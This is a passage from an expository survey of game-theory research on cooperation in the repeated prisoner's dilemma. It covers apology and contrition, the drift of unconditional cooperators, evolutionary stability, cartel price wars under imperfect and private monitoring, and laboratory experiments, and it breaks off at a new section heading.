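Contrition also relies on both players knowing that a mistake occurred. Suppose Ann and Bob are both contrite and both cooperate in round 4, but Ann believes that Bob defected. She now considers him in bad standing, so she defects in round 5 and thinks this is justified. Bob knows that he cooperated, so he sees her defection as unprovoked and retaliates in round 6. Ann sees a second unprovoked defection and defects again in round 7. Neither ever has a reason to be contrite, because each believes that only the other has done wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues found that this sequence continues indefinitely, with an average payoff of (T + S)/2, or 2.5 with Axelrod's payoffs.

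Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the same misunderstanding. Ann defects in round 5 because she thinks Bob exploited her, both defect in round 6, and both cooperate in round 7. The strategy doesn't depend on who defected first, so it recovers even if the players disagree about that. Generous TFT recovers for a similar reason, since its forgiveness doesn't depend on who was at fault.

Boerlijst and colleagues also propose Prudent Pavlov, a more cautious version of win-stay, lose-shift that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. It recovers from both kinds of error. The longer punishment deters more partners, because in a long match a partner does better by cooperating whenever three rounds of cooperation are worth more than one exploitation followed by two rounds of mutual defection. Axelrod's payoffs meet that condition, 9 to 7. ALLD can exploit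 Prudent Pavlov only every third round. But each accident leads to four more defections, compared with two for ordinary win-stay, lose-shift.

The table compares the five rules in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Generous TFT forgives with probability 1/3. The last column gives the share of the population that must play a strategy before it earns more than defection, when everyone else defects. The last two columns are for games without noise.

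| | Further defections after one accident | Recovers from a misperception | Loss to ALLD | Share needed among defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | One a round, until another mistake | No | 1 | 6% |
| Contrite TFT | 1 | No | 1 | 6% |
| Generous TFT | 2 on average | Yes | 4 | 33% |
| Prudent Pavlov | 4 | Yes | 3.7 | 29% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | Yes | 5.3 | 56% |

The rules that recover from a misperception are the ones that lose more to a committed defector, for a simple reason. If the players disagree about who was at fault, cooperation can resume only if someone cooperates with a partner who, as far as he can tell, has just defected without excuse. ALLD looks exactly like such a partner and collects every time. Which side of the table suits an agent depends on how often it expects to misread its partners and how often it expects to meet defectors. (Longer memories and shared records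 can ease the choice, but they bring difficulties of their own.)

### Why an apology has to cost something

People who make a mistake usually apologise rather than wait for retaliation. Contrite TFT already contains a kind of apology, because the player at fault cooperates while the other retaliates, but the pair loses a second round of mutual cooperation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) consider this inefficient and model an explicit apology in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*. A player who defects by mistake pays the partner an amount γ before the next round, and the partner continues to cooperate. The payment moves points from one player to the other without destroying any.

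This arrangement fails if apologising is free, because a partner who forgives every defection that comes with an apology lets a defector take b in every round. If each apology instead requires giving the partner γ, that defector earns b − γ a round, while an honest cooperator earns b − c. Defecting and apologising therefore earns more than cooperating whenever γ is less than c. When γ is greater than c, it earns less, and someone who cooperates with a habitual apologiser at least recovers the c she gave up. An honest player loses much less to apologies because she gives up γ only after a slip, perhaps in one round out of twenty, while the habitual apologiser gives it up every round.

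Apology also avoids a limit on generous TFT, which can forgive only some defections because it must retaliate against the rest to keep partners from exploiting it. When the offender gives up some payoff to apologize, that loss deters defection, so the partner can forgive every time.

Adjusting how many points an apology takes does not solve the problem alone, though, because a defector may refuse to apologise. Han and colleagues combined apology with a prior agreement. A player using their main strategy offers to cooperate for the whole relationship and gives up 1 point to set up the agreement. If the other player declines, the two do not play. If the other accepts but later defects without apologising, the relationship ends and the offender owes a penalty of 2.5 points. They simulated this strategy in a population of 100 alongside ALLC, ALLD, players who accept the agreement but then defect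 without apologising, and players who defect and apologise every time. Players lost 1 point by cooperating, which gave the partner 2, and lost 2 points by apologising. Relationships lasted ten rounds on average, and 5% of moves went wrong. Because new strategies appeared very rarely, nearly everyone used the same strategy at any time. For 75% of the time, it was the agreement-and-apology strategy.

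When Han and colleagues removed the agreement and its penalty, a strategy that relied on apology alone held the population only 23% of the time, compared with 48% for players who accepted apologies but never made any. By their analysis, apology without an agreement can beat these players only if the benefit of cooperation is more than six times its cost. Apology alone therefore helps mainly where cooperation is so beneficial that TFT and win-stay, lose-shift already sustain high levels of it.

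When TFT, generous TFT and win-stay, lose-shift joined the population, the agreement-and-apology strategy still did best across the noise levels tested, from 0% to 20%. Without that strategy, defectors took over. The contest was not quite even, because the agreement-and-apology strategy could refuse to play, draw up contracts and collect penalties, while the others could only cooperate or defect.

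Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, gave players more freedom after an agreement broke down. Players could stop playing, play TFT, cooperate or defect. Without apologies, the most successful players offered an agreement, kept to it, and defected for the rest of the relationship if the other side broke it, even by accident. As with grim trigger, a single mistake can end a good partnership. These unforgiving players still raised overall cooperation, because others kept to the agreement to avoid revenge.

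Apology improved on this when it reduced a player's payoff by more than cooperating did but by less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. Players who apologised for their slips and forgave others then did best. If apologising reduced the payoff by less than cooperating did, fakers took over and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had sustained. If the reduction was far too large, honest players lost so much through their own accidents that revenge again worked better. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues then let players choose both how much to offer and how much to demand. Players who demanded a larger apology than they would offer always did badly, because two such players could never settle a mistake.

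Visible guilt, like money, can make an apology believable. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models apologies backed by guilt that is hard to fake. Fakers in the model defect, apologise and sometimes fail to convince, while honest players always convince. Sincere apologisers gain more from being forgiven, because they return to a long spell of cooperation, whereas a faker gets one more round of exploitation before having to apologise again. Sincere apology evolved more readily when relationships were long, guilt was hard to fake, and apologising took a small or moderate amount from the player's payoff. Readable guilt can partly replace that loss, so a player whose remorse others can see needs to give up less. Human guilt offers only partial help, since Rosenstock and O'Connor note that it has no fixed facial expression or posture, unlike some other emotions.

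Evidence from people fits parts of this account. Han and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe to support the idea that sincere apologies need to be costly. They also cite findings that customers are much more likely to stay with a company that apologises for its mistakes, and that apologies after medical errors lead to fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The last two findings show that apologising can benefit the person or company that does it, but not how costly an apology has to be. In all the models, mistakes are errors of action and both sides know who defected, whereas in most real disputes this is less certain. If Ann wrongly believes that Bob failed to deliver, she will wait for a payment that he sees no reason to make, and a rule that punishes missing apologies will then punish Bob even though he cooperated.

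## How unconditional cooperators undermine reciprocity, from 1987

Besides being exploited itself, ALLC can harm players who retaliate. Defectors do not invade a population of TFT players because defecting against TFT brings no advantage. If enough players stop retaliating, defecting becomes advantageous, and the remaining TFT players suffer along with everyone else.

### How ALLC spreads unnoticed

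In a population of TFT players who never make mistakes, nobody defects, so nobody retaliates. An ALLC player who joins them behaves as they do and earns the same 20 points a match (with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, as before). Selection favors neither strategy, so the share of ALLC rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. A single ALLC newcomer in a population of N players has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. With 100 players that is only 1%, but mutation or experimentation can keep supplying newcomers.

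Let z be the share of ALLC, with TFT making up the rest. A rare defector gets b in every round from an ALLC player and b only once from a TFT player, so it expects a total of

zb/(1 − δ) + (1 − z)b.

The residents each earn (b − c)/(1 − δ). The defector earns more than they do when

z > 1 − c/(δb).

In the example, this tipping share is 1 − 1/2.7, or about 63%. It falls to 33% at δ = 0.5 and does not exceed 67% even in an endless relationship.

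A defector's expected score rises from 3 points when everyone plays tit for tat (TFT) to 30 when everyone always cooperates (ALLC), or by 0.27 points for each extra percentage point of ALLC players. Other players' readiness to retaliate deters defectors, which protects ALLC players too. ALLC players weaken that deterrence, but they have no reason to notice because they lose nothing until a defector arrives.

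Defectors can spread once ALLC passes 63%, but they don't necessarily take over. An ALLC player loses 10 points to a defector, while a TFT player loses only 1, so ALLC declines relative to TFT while defectors are present. Under the replicator dynamics, TFT's share of the population grows whenever defectors are present and that share is above 1/18, the same share TFT needs to invade ALLD. Suppose ALLC has drifted up to 80% when a few defectors arrive. They grow to about 30% of the population, then run short of ALLC players to exploit and die out, leaving roughly 69% TFT and 31% ALLC. Defectors take over only if ALLC first drifts above about 94%.

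### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses its moves at random, can be evolutionarily stable. This cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how reciprocity evolves, including that reciprocal strategies could be evolutionarily stable.

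Two kinds of newcomer together can do more damage to TFT than drift alone. One is tit for two tats, which scores the same as TFT while everyone cooperates. The other is suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. When TFT meets a suspicious player, they take turns defecting for the whole match and TFT earns about 8.9 points. Tit for two tats overlooks the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on and tit for two tats earns 17. If mutation keeps a few suspicious players around, selection therefore favours tit for two tats over TFT. The suspicious players also benefit, earning 21 points against tit for two tats, more than the 20 that tit for two tats earns against itself.

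The difficulty is general because a pure strategy that plays against itself always produces the same sequence of moves. A rival that makes the same moves in that sequence earns the same payoff, even if it would behave differently after another history. Which of the two does better then depends on how each responds to a rare third strategy that creates such a history. If relationships last long enough, every resident strategy, including one that always defects, has some rival that does better than it when a particular rare strategy is present.

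Boyd's later paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, points out that a pure strategy can be stable after all if players always have some chance of making a mistake. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only mistakes produce. Contrite TFT can meet this condition, but plain TFT can't.

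### When mistakes favour ALLC

Mistakes make plain TFT's position worse, because ALLC no longer needs luck to spread. *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (Baek, Yi and Jeong, 2017) gives formulas for the average payoff per round in a very long match. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% chance that each move goes wrong, the formulas yield the following payoffs for the strategy on the left.

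| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.98 | 1.95 | −0.96 |
| TFT | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| ALLD | 2.96 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Two TFT players average only 1 point a round because they spend so much of the match retaliating. An ALLC player among them earns nearly twice as much because it never retaliates against accidental defections. ALLC does not quite eliminate TFT, because a TFT player among ALLC players earns slightly more than they do. It answers each accidental defection with one of its own and keeps the points it would have given up by cooperating that round. The population would settle at about 99% ALLC and 1% TFT. A defector entering this population would average 2.93 points a round, while everyone else would average 1.98.

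In an infinitely large population, this need not end in permanent defection. Baek and colleagues found that the shares of the three strategies circle around a point where ALLC and ALLD are equally common. With the numbers above, each strategy makes up about a third of the population at that point. A little mutation makes the population settle there.

Smaller populations can lose a strategy, and this changes the result. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied endless matches with rare mistakes in finite populations. Mutations were so rare that nearly everyone used the same strategy at any given time. With only ALLD and TFT available, a large population spent almost all its time at TFT, provided that b exceeded c. When ALLC was added, the population spent almost all its time at ALLD.

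Nothing else changed between the two cases, so the comparison isolates the harm that ALLC does. A single ALLC player has a fair chance of taking over a TFT population, and a single defector has a fair chance of taking over an ALLC population, however many players there are. The chance that a TFT player takes over from ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows. (Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this trap by exploiting ALLC after an accident.)

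### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Evolutionary simulations had produced such collapses in cooperation for years. In 1987 Axelrod evolved a population of 20 strategies that could respond to the last three rounds. Strategies resembling TFT did well, but cooperation sometimes gave way to defection before reciprocal strategies restored it. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's simulations, generous TFT led to the collapse. While everybody cooperates, a player who would forgive nine defections in ten earns as much as one who would forgive one in ten, so the population can drift towards more forgiveness until defecting earns more than cooperating.

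In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) reduced the cycle to three strategies: always defect (ALLD), tit-for-tat (TFT) and always cooperate (ALLC). Matches had a fixed number of rounds, each strategy could mutate into either of the others with equal probability, and TFT's payoff was slightly reduced to reflect the complexity of monitoring its partner. The population moved from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC, and back to ALLD. Only ALLD was strictly the best reply to itself, yet the population could spend practically all its time at TFT.

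Van Veelen and García (2012) explain in *In and out of Equilibrium II* that the share of time a population spends at each strategy depends on how hard that strategy is to replace. Defectors replace ALLC quickly, so the population never stays there long. When the complexity cost is small, ALLC has only a tiny advantage over TFT, so it replaces TFT mostly by luck. TFT replaces ALLD easily if matches are long and the population is small. At δ = 0.99, two TFT players among 98 defectors earn more than the defectors. Under these conditions, the population spends the most time at TFT.

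A larger population or a higher complexity cost makes ALLD harder to replace, and the population then stays longest at ALLD. The 2005 result therefore shows that cycling populations can cooperate most of the time, but it gives no general reason to expect them to.

Van Veelen and García also penalised complexity in a model with many more possible strategies. They represented each strategy as a machine with internal states and subtracted a fixed penalty from its payoff for every state. ALLC and ALLD need one state each, and TFT needs two. When everyone cooperates, TFT never retaliates but still incurs the penalty for its extra state, so ALLC earns strictly more. With any penalty, however small, ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. In their simulations of endless matches, mutual cooperation was worth 2 points a round more than mutual defection, and a penalty of 0.1 per state was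 enough to bring cooperation close to zero. As the penalty shrank, cooperation rose towards its level with no penalty.

Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that mutation can keep defectors from winning permanently even when TFT has a complexity cost. Without mutation, ALLD took over their infinitely large population. Allowing just one kind of mutation, from any of the three strategies to any other, produced lasting cycles for some mutation rates and complexity costs, even when that mutation turned TFT players into ALLC players.

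### Why every winner can lose

The cycle does not depend on having only three strategies. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that every equilibrium can be upset by what they call an indirect invasion. A newcomer that earns the same as the residents spreads by chance, and its presence allows a second newcomer to invade that could not have done so alone. In a TFT population, ALLC is the first newcomer and ALLD is the second.

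Indirect invasions can also restore cooperation. Among defectors, suspicious tit for tat always defects and earns the same as they do, so it can drift in. Suppose a newcomer then cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner afterwards. Against ALLD it loses 1.9 points in the running example. Against a suspicious player it loses 1 point in the first round, after which both cooperate, and it ends up with 17 points. Once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population, the newcomer earns more than the defectors.

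Both paths begin with a response the residents never use. TFT players who only meet cooperators can lose their readiness to retaliate without earning any less. Likewise, defectors who never meet a cooperator can become ready to return cooperation. A more sophisticated strategy has the same problem, because it too has responses it never uses against itself.

García and van Veelen tested this with simulated strategies of unlimited complexity, again built as machines with internal states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move a machine makes in a state, or change which state comes next. They used populations of 512 and 1,024, with an average of four rounds per match (δ = 0.75), a mutation probability of one in 10,000, and payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In both populations, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. They conclude that how agents explore new strategies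 affects the level of cooperation more than how clever the agents are.

However, "no strategy can win" is too strong a claim about agents that make mistakes. The proof depends on newcomers earning exactly the same as the residents, and mistakes can break those ties, as they do for contrite TFT. Drift is most dangerous when agents cooperate so reliably that they almost never need to retaliate.

### Keeping retaliation in use

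A small, steady inflow of defectors can also break the tie between TFT and ALLC. In the running example, TFT earns 9 points more than ALLC in each match against a defector. If defectors make up 2% of the population, TFT averages 0.18 points more per match. That advantage is small compared with a total of about 20 points, but selection can act on it.

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that this effect can be large. They simulated 100 players who chose among ALLD, ALLC and a version of generous TFT that forgives one defection in ten. A cooperator gave up 70% of the benefit the other player received, which makes cooperation hard to sustain. At each update, a player either switched to a random strategy, with probability u, or compared payoffs with another player and tended to copy that player's strategy if it had done better. When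 u was 0.4% or less, almost everyone defected almost all the time. When u was between about 2.5% and 6%, most players used generous TFT and about 90% of moves were cooperative.

Frequent mutation helped in two ways. It kept a few defectors around, so generous tit-for-tat earned more than unconditional cooperation (ALLC), and ALLC could not spread by drift. It also kept reintroducing generous tit-for-tat players among defectors, until there were enough of them to do well together. When mutation was too frequent, random choices outweighed selection, and defection became the best response to the resulting mixture. Tkadlec and colleagues note that experiments suggest people try new strategies far more often than models with rare mutation assume. Someone who maintains a population of artificial agents could get a similar effect by regularly testing the agents against defectors, so that any agent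 that has lost its ability to retaliate scores worse.

Population structure can also help, since a defector surrounded by other defectors has nobody to exploit. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* describes a simulation in which ALLC, ALLD, TFT and random players occupy the sites of a grid, play repeatedly against their neighbours, and adopt the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. When players made no mistakes, defectors spread briefly before TFT came to dominate, and most runs stopped changing within a few tens of steps. This is evidence that TFT can recover from an invasion when players interact locally. It is weaker evidence about slow drift, because ALLC was present from the start and players copied only the top scorer.

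Other assumptions about mutation make cooperation look less secure. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) studied all eight deterministic strategies that specify a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, TFT was the most common over a wide range of conditions. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, that range became much smaller. Losing cooperation then takes fewer mutations than regaining it, because TFT becomes ALLC with one change, to its reply to defection, while ALLD needs two changes to become TFT.

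The choice of strategies also matters. In their 2025 paper, García and Traulsen object that two of the three strategies in the 2005 model are cooperative, so a population would spend about two thirds of its time at a cooperative strategy even if selection were so weak that payoffs hardly mattered. They also found that strategies a modeller would normally leave out, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, can become about as common as ALLD. They still consider the small model useful if researchers check its results against a complete set of strategies. Their objection mainly concerns how much of the time a population cooperates. The tipping share for ALLC comes directly from the payoffs, so it stays at 63% in the example regardless of which other strategies the modeller leaves out.

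## Cooperation when the parties see different things, from the 1990s

A conditional cooperator can retaliate only against defections it detects, and often it has only indirect evidence of them. A member of a cartel can't see how much its rivals produce, but it can see the market price. Economists call such evidence a signal. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own imperfect signal of what the other did, so neither knows what the other has seen. (Third parties who form private opinions of someone's reputation face the same difficulty, as do AI agents that learn to detect defection from their own observations.)

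### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price. The price also depends on demand, which no firm observes, so a low price could result from weak demand or a rival's overproduction. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

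In equilibrium nobody overproduces, because the extra profit does not make up for the greater risk of a price war. Every firm knows this, so when the price falls they all know that demand was weak. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproduction would go unpunished and the agreement would collapse. Once the others have returned to competitive output, each firm also does best by returning to it.

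Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s fitted this model well. In their example, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for the rail cartel, each week has a 2.5% chance of a price low enough to start a ten-week price war, so there is about one price war a year. In this model the price wars help sustain the cartel, though observers had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing.

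### How much false alarms take away

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce worked out in 1991 how much these punishments reduce payoffs. Suppose two players see the same signal, which is either good or bad. If both cooperate, the signal is bad with probability a, the false-alarm rate. If one defects, the signal is bad with a higher probability d, the detection rate. Let L = d/a, the number of times more likely a bad signal is when one player defects than when both cooperate. Let g = T − R, the immediate gain from defecting.

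Let X be the future payoff that each player loses, on average, when the signal is bad. Cheating raises the chance of that loss from a to d, so cooperating is the better choice when

(d − a)X ≥ g.

The mildest punishment that works is therefore X = g/(d − a). Even if nobody cheats, a bad signal arrives with probability a, so each round of cooperation lowers a player's expected payoff by aX, which equals g/(L − 1). For strategies that treat both players alike, the best average payoff per round is

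R − g/(L − 1).

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, R = 2 and g = 1. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 50% detection, L is 10 and the average payoff is about 1.89. Perfect detection would double L and raise the average to 1.95. Cutting false alarms to 1% instead would raise it to 1.98. With false alarms still at 5%, cooperation would be impossible if detection fell below 7.5%, because the formula would give a payoff below zero, which is what two defectors earn.

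The formula holds only if δ is high enough that the players have sufficient future cooperation to lose. In the example, X has to be 2.2 points. The harshest punishment, defecting for the rest of the match, takes away 1.89 × δ/(1 − δ) points, which is at least 2.2 only when δ is 0.54 or more. When players could see each other's moves, TFT needed a δ of only 1/3.

At δ = 0.9, defecting forever after a bad signal is much harsher than necessary and lowers the average to 1.38. Defecting for two rounds and then starting again raises it to 1.84. If the players instead use a shared random draw that gives each bad signal a 13% chance of ending cooperation, the average reaches 1.89. Like generous TFT, this leaves most apparent defections unpunished.

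Greater patience does not remove the loss of g/(L − 1), because the signal does not show who cheated and a punishment therefore has to hurt both players. If the signal does point to a culprit, the players can shift payoff from the suspect to the other player, as contrite TFT does after a mistake, and lose much less in total. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that a version of the folk theorem holds in this case under public monitoring.

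### Why grim punishment unravels under private monitoring

Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a private signal of the other's move, and each signal is independently wrong 10% of the time. Both plan to play grim trigger, so each will cooperate until the first signal that the other has defected, and then defect forever. As before, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

In round 1 both cooperate, but Ann sees a bad signal. She knows that a grim player cooperates in round 1, so the signal must be wrong. There is a 90% chance that Bob saw a good signal about her, in which case he will cooperate again. If she defects, he will probably notice and stop cooperating. Defecting from now on is worth about 3.0 points to her, while cooperating for the rest of the match, whatever she sees, is worth about 4.2.

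Ann therefore ignores the signal. But Bob can predict this, and he gains by defecting if she ignores bad signals. A public signal would avoid this problem, because Ann would know that Bob had seen the same bad signal and was about to defect, so her best reply would be to defect too.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) state the point more generally in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. If a player is sure that the partner is cooperating, a bad signal can only be noise, and the player has no reason to act on it. Any equilibrium with cooperation must therefore include some randomness, and theorists have found two ways to add it.

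### Doubt about the partner, or indifference

Tadashi Sekiguchi's 1997 solution gives players a reason to believe bad signals. Before the match, each player secretly picks grim trigger or ALLD at random. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob picked ALLD. A bad signal in round 1 raises her estimate to 69%, and a good one lowers it to 3%. With the right initial odds, a player wants to defect after a bad signal and keep cooperating after good ones. Theorists call this a belief-based equilibrium because each player acts on an estimate of what the other is likely to do.

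Patience is a problem here because Ann values a long relationship so much that she would rather give Bob another chance even after a bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues note that this happens at δ = 0.9. The remedy is to split the match into interleaved games, for example one made up of rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, and to use the signals from each game only in that game. With three such games, the chance of reaching the next round of the same game is 0.73 instead of 0.9.

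Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999 discussion paper, published in a journal in 2002) uses strategies that make the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. Bob earns the same either way, so he doesn't need to guess what Ann has seen.

The simplest such strategy cooperates with probability p after a good signal and with a lower probability q after a bad one. Let ε be the chance that a signal is wrong. If Bob cooperates, he loses c now and raises the chance that Ann sees a good signal by 1 − 2ε. A good signal makes her more likely to cooperate in the next round by p − q, and her cooperation is worth b to him. He is indifferent when

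c = δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q)b.

With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, p − q is 0.46, so Ann can cooperate always after a good signal and 54% of the time after a bad one. Noisier signals require a larger gap between p and q. Since the gap can't exceed 1, this strategy stops working in the example when more than about 31% of signals are wrong.

If Ann also cooperates in the first round, Bob expects 18.75 points over the match whatever he does, close to the 20 each player would get from perfect cooperation. But if he always defects, Ann loses 6.25 points. Of the rules for handling mistakes compared earlier, even win-stay, lose-shift lost less than that to ALLD (5.3 points).

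Bob also stops being indifferent if δ is slightly lower than Ann assumed or the signals are slightly noisier, and he then strictly prefers to defect. Ann can guard against this by forgiving less, but then Bob's best reply is to cooperate whatever he sees. If both players forgive less, each does better by giving up retaliation, and the population can move towards ALLC. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* proves that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski's *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2004) found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, such strategies cannot produce a folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

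### Comparing notes

If the players can talk, they can turn private signals into a shared record. Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, analysed this in 1998. But if Ann's report of a bad signal starts a punishment that also hurts her, she will keep quiet. One solution is to let her report change Bob's future payoff but not her own, so she gains nothing by lying.

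Players can also reduce the loss from false alarms by reporting only every few rounds. In the earlier example with 5% false alarms and 50% detection, suppose nobody learns the signals until two rounds have passed, and the players punish only if both signals were bad. The loss of 0.11 then comes once every two rounds instead of every round, and the average payoff rises from 1.89 to 1.94. Without the delay, a player who knew that the first signal was good could safely cheat in the second round. Private signals provide this delay automatically, since a player doesn't know what the partner has seen until the partner reports it.

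But rarer punishments have to be harsher. Someone who cheats in one of the two rounds now gets caught only if the other round produces a false alarm, so the punishment has to take away about 44 points instead of 2.2. That requires a δ of about 0.96, or matches of 25 rounds on average. Waiting for three bad signals in a row would require a punishment of nearly 900 points and matches of roughly 450 rounds.

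Real cartels try to share information. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to make their sales known to one another. The members also bought from each other to transfer profits, much as the theory suggests they should once they can tell who has sold too much.

In *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2012) extended the folk theorem by allowing cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can verify. He proved that players who can communicate this way can sustain payoffs better than those of a one-shot equilibrium if the signals meet a certain condition, which is roughly that the other players' signals distinguish between a player's different actions.

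A decade later he proved, in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022), that two players need neither messages nor a shared random draw. Without them, the folk theorem still holds in all but exceptional cases if each player can receive enough different signals. So mutual cooperation is possible in principle under private monitoring, but the proof doesn't help much in building an agent. Like other folk theorems, it applies only to patient players and leaves many equilibria possible. The strategies in this literature are also extremely complex, and an agent gains by following its part only if its partner follows the matching one.

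### What people do with noisy information

People manage with much simpler rules. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer flipped one intended move in eight. Both players saw the moves that resulted, but neither could tell whether the other's defection was deliberate. Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

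The table shows how often people cooperated in their last four matches. It also shows what some strategies would have earned per match against the estimated mix of strategies in each treatment.

| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| ALLC | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| TFT | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
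| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| ALLD | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

At the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), always defecting is the only equilibrium, and ALLD earned the most. At the higher ratios, the highest-earning strategies that people used all waited for more than one defection before retaliating. ALLC earned less than TFT at every ratio, but at b/c = 4 it earned only 3% less, and much more than ALLD. When cooperation is that valuable and a quarter or less of the population defects, an individual player who never retaliates loses very little.

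Noise made people slower to retaliate. At b/c = 4, people went on cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time without noise, 77% of the time when the computer flipped one move in sixteen, and 66% of the time when it flipped one in eight. Overall cooperation in the three treatments was 78%, 82% and 59%, so the lower error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. Many people said afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that, with one flip in sixteen, 24% of players used tit for two tats and 42% waited for three defections in a row before retaliating. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in the main treatments, even at b/c = 4, where it is an equilibrium.

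Other players can exploit such patience. At b/c = 4, a player who defected first and then played tit for two tats would have earned 0.2% more than the best strategy people used. Nobody seems to have tried it, and such a small advantage would have been hard to discover in about eleven matches. FORRT's replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a significant effect in the same direction.

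Aoyagi and colleagues tested private monitoring directly with 206 people in New York, using δ = 0.9 and a benefit 3.8 times the cost. One group saw their partners' actual moves. The other two groups saw signals of the moves, which were wrong 10% of the time. In one of these groups, each player saw both players' signals, and in the other, each saw only their own signal about the partner. The 2015 version of the paper gives these results for the last four matches, with estimated shares for the strategies.

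| | Moves visible | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| ALLC | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| ALLD | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Strategies that tolerate a bad signal | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People with private signals cooperated as often as people who could see each other's moves, which is surprising because theorists had struggled to show that such cooperation was possible. In the published version (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), people sustained cooperation in all three groups and used more complex and more lenient strategies when the signals were noisy.

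The participants did not appear to be playing Ely and Välimäki's simplest strategy. Under that strategy, people with noisy signals would react more strongly to the latest signal than people who see the moves. The gap between their cooperation rates after good and bad signals would be 0.37, compared with 0.29 for people who see the moves. The actual gaps were 0.30 with private signals, 0.25 with public signals and 0.35 with visible moves, so the noisy groups reacted less. Matsushima and Toyama's 2013 experiment on private monitoring also found weaker reactions when signals were noisier.

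The most common cooperative strategy with private signals, at about 20%, was to keep a running count. The count starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal, falls by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the count is not negative. Once a partner has built up a good record, the player keeps cooperating after an isolated bad signal but stops if bad signals accumulate. However, if signals are accurate, a partner who has brought the count up to 2 can defect in every other round without retaliation, because the count only moves between 1 and 2.

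## Choosing partners and leaving them, from the 1990s

In all the matches described so far, two players stay together until chance ends the match. A player who meets a defector can only retaliate or put up with it, and retaliation can turn one mistake into a long series of defections. Customers, employees and traders can often leave and find someone else instead. An agent that always cooperates but leaves after a defection loses c to each defector it meets, just as TFT does, and never has to defect itself.

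### Early models of leaving

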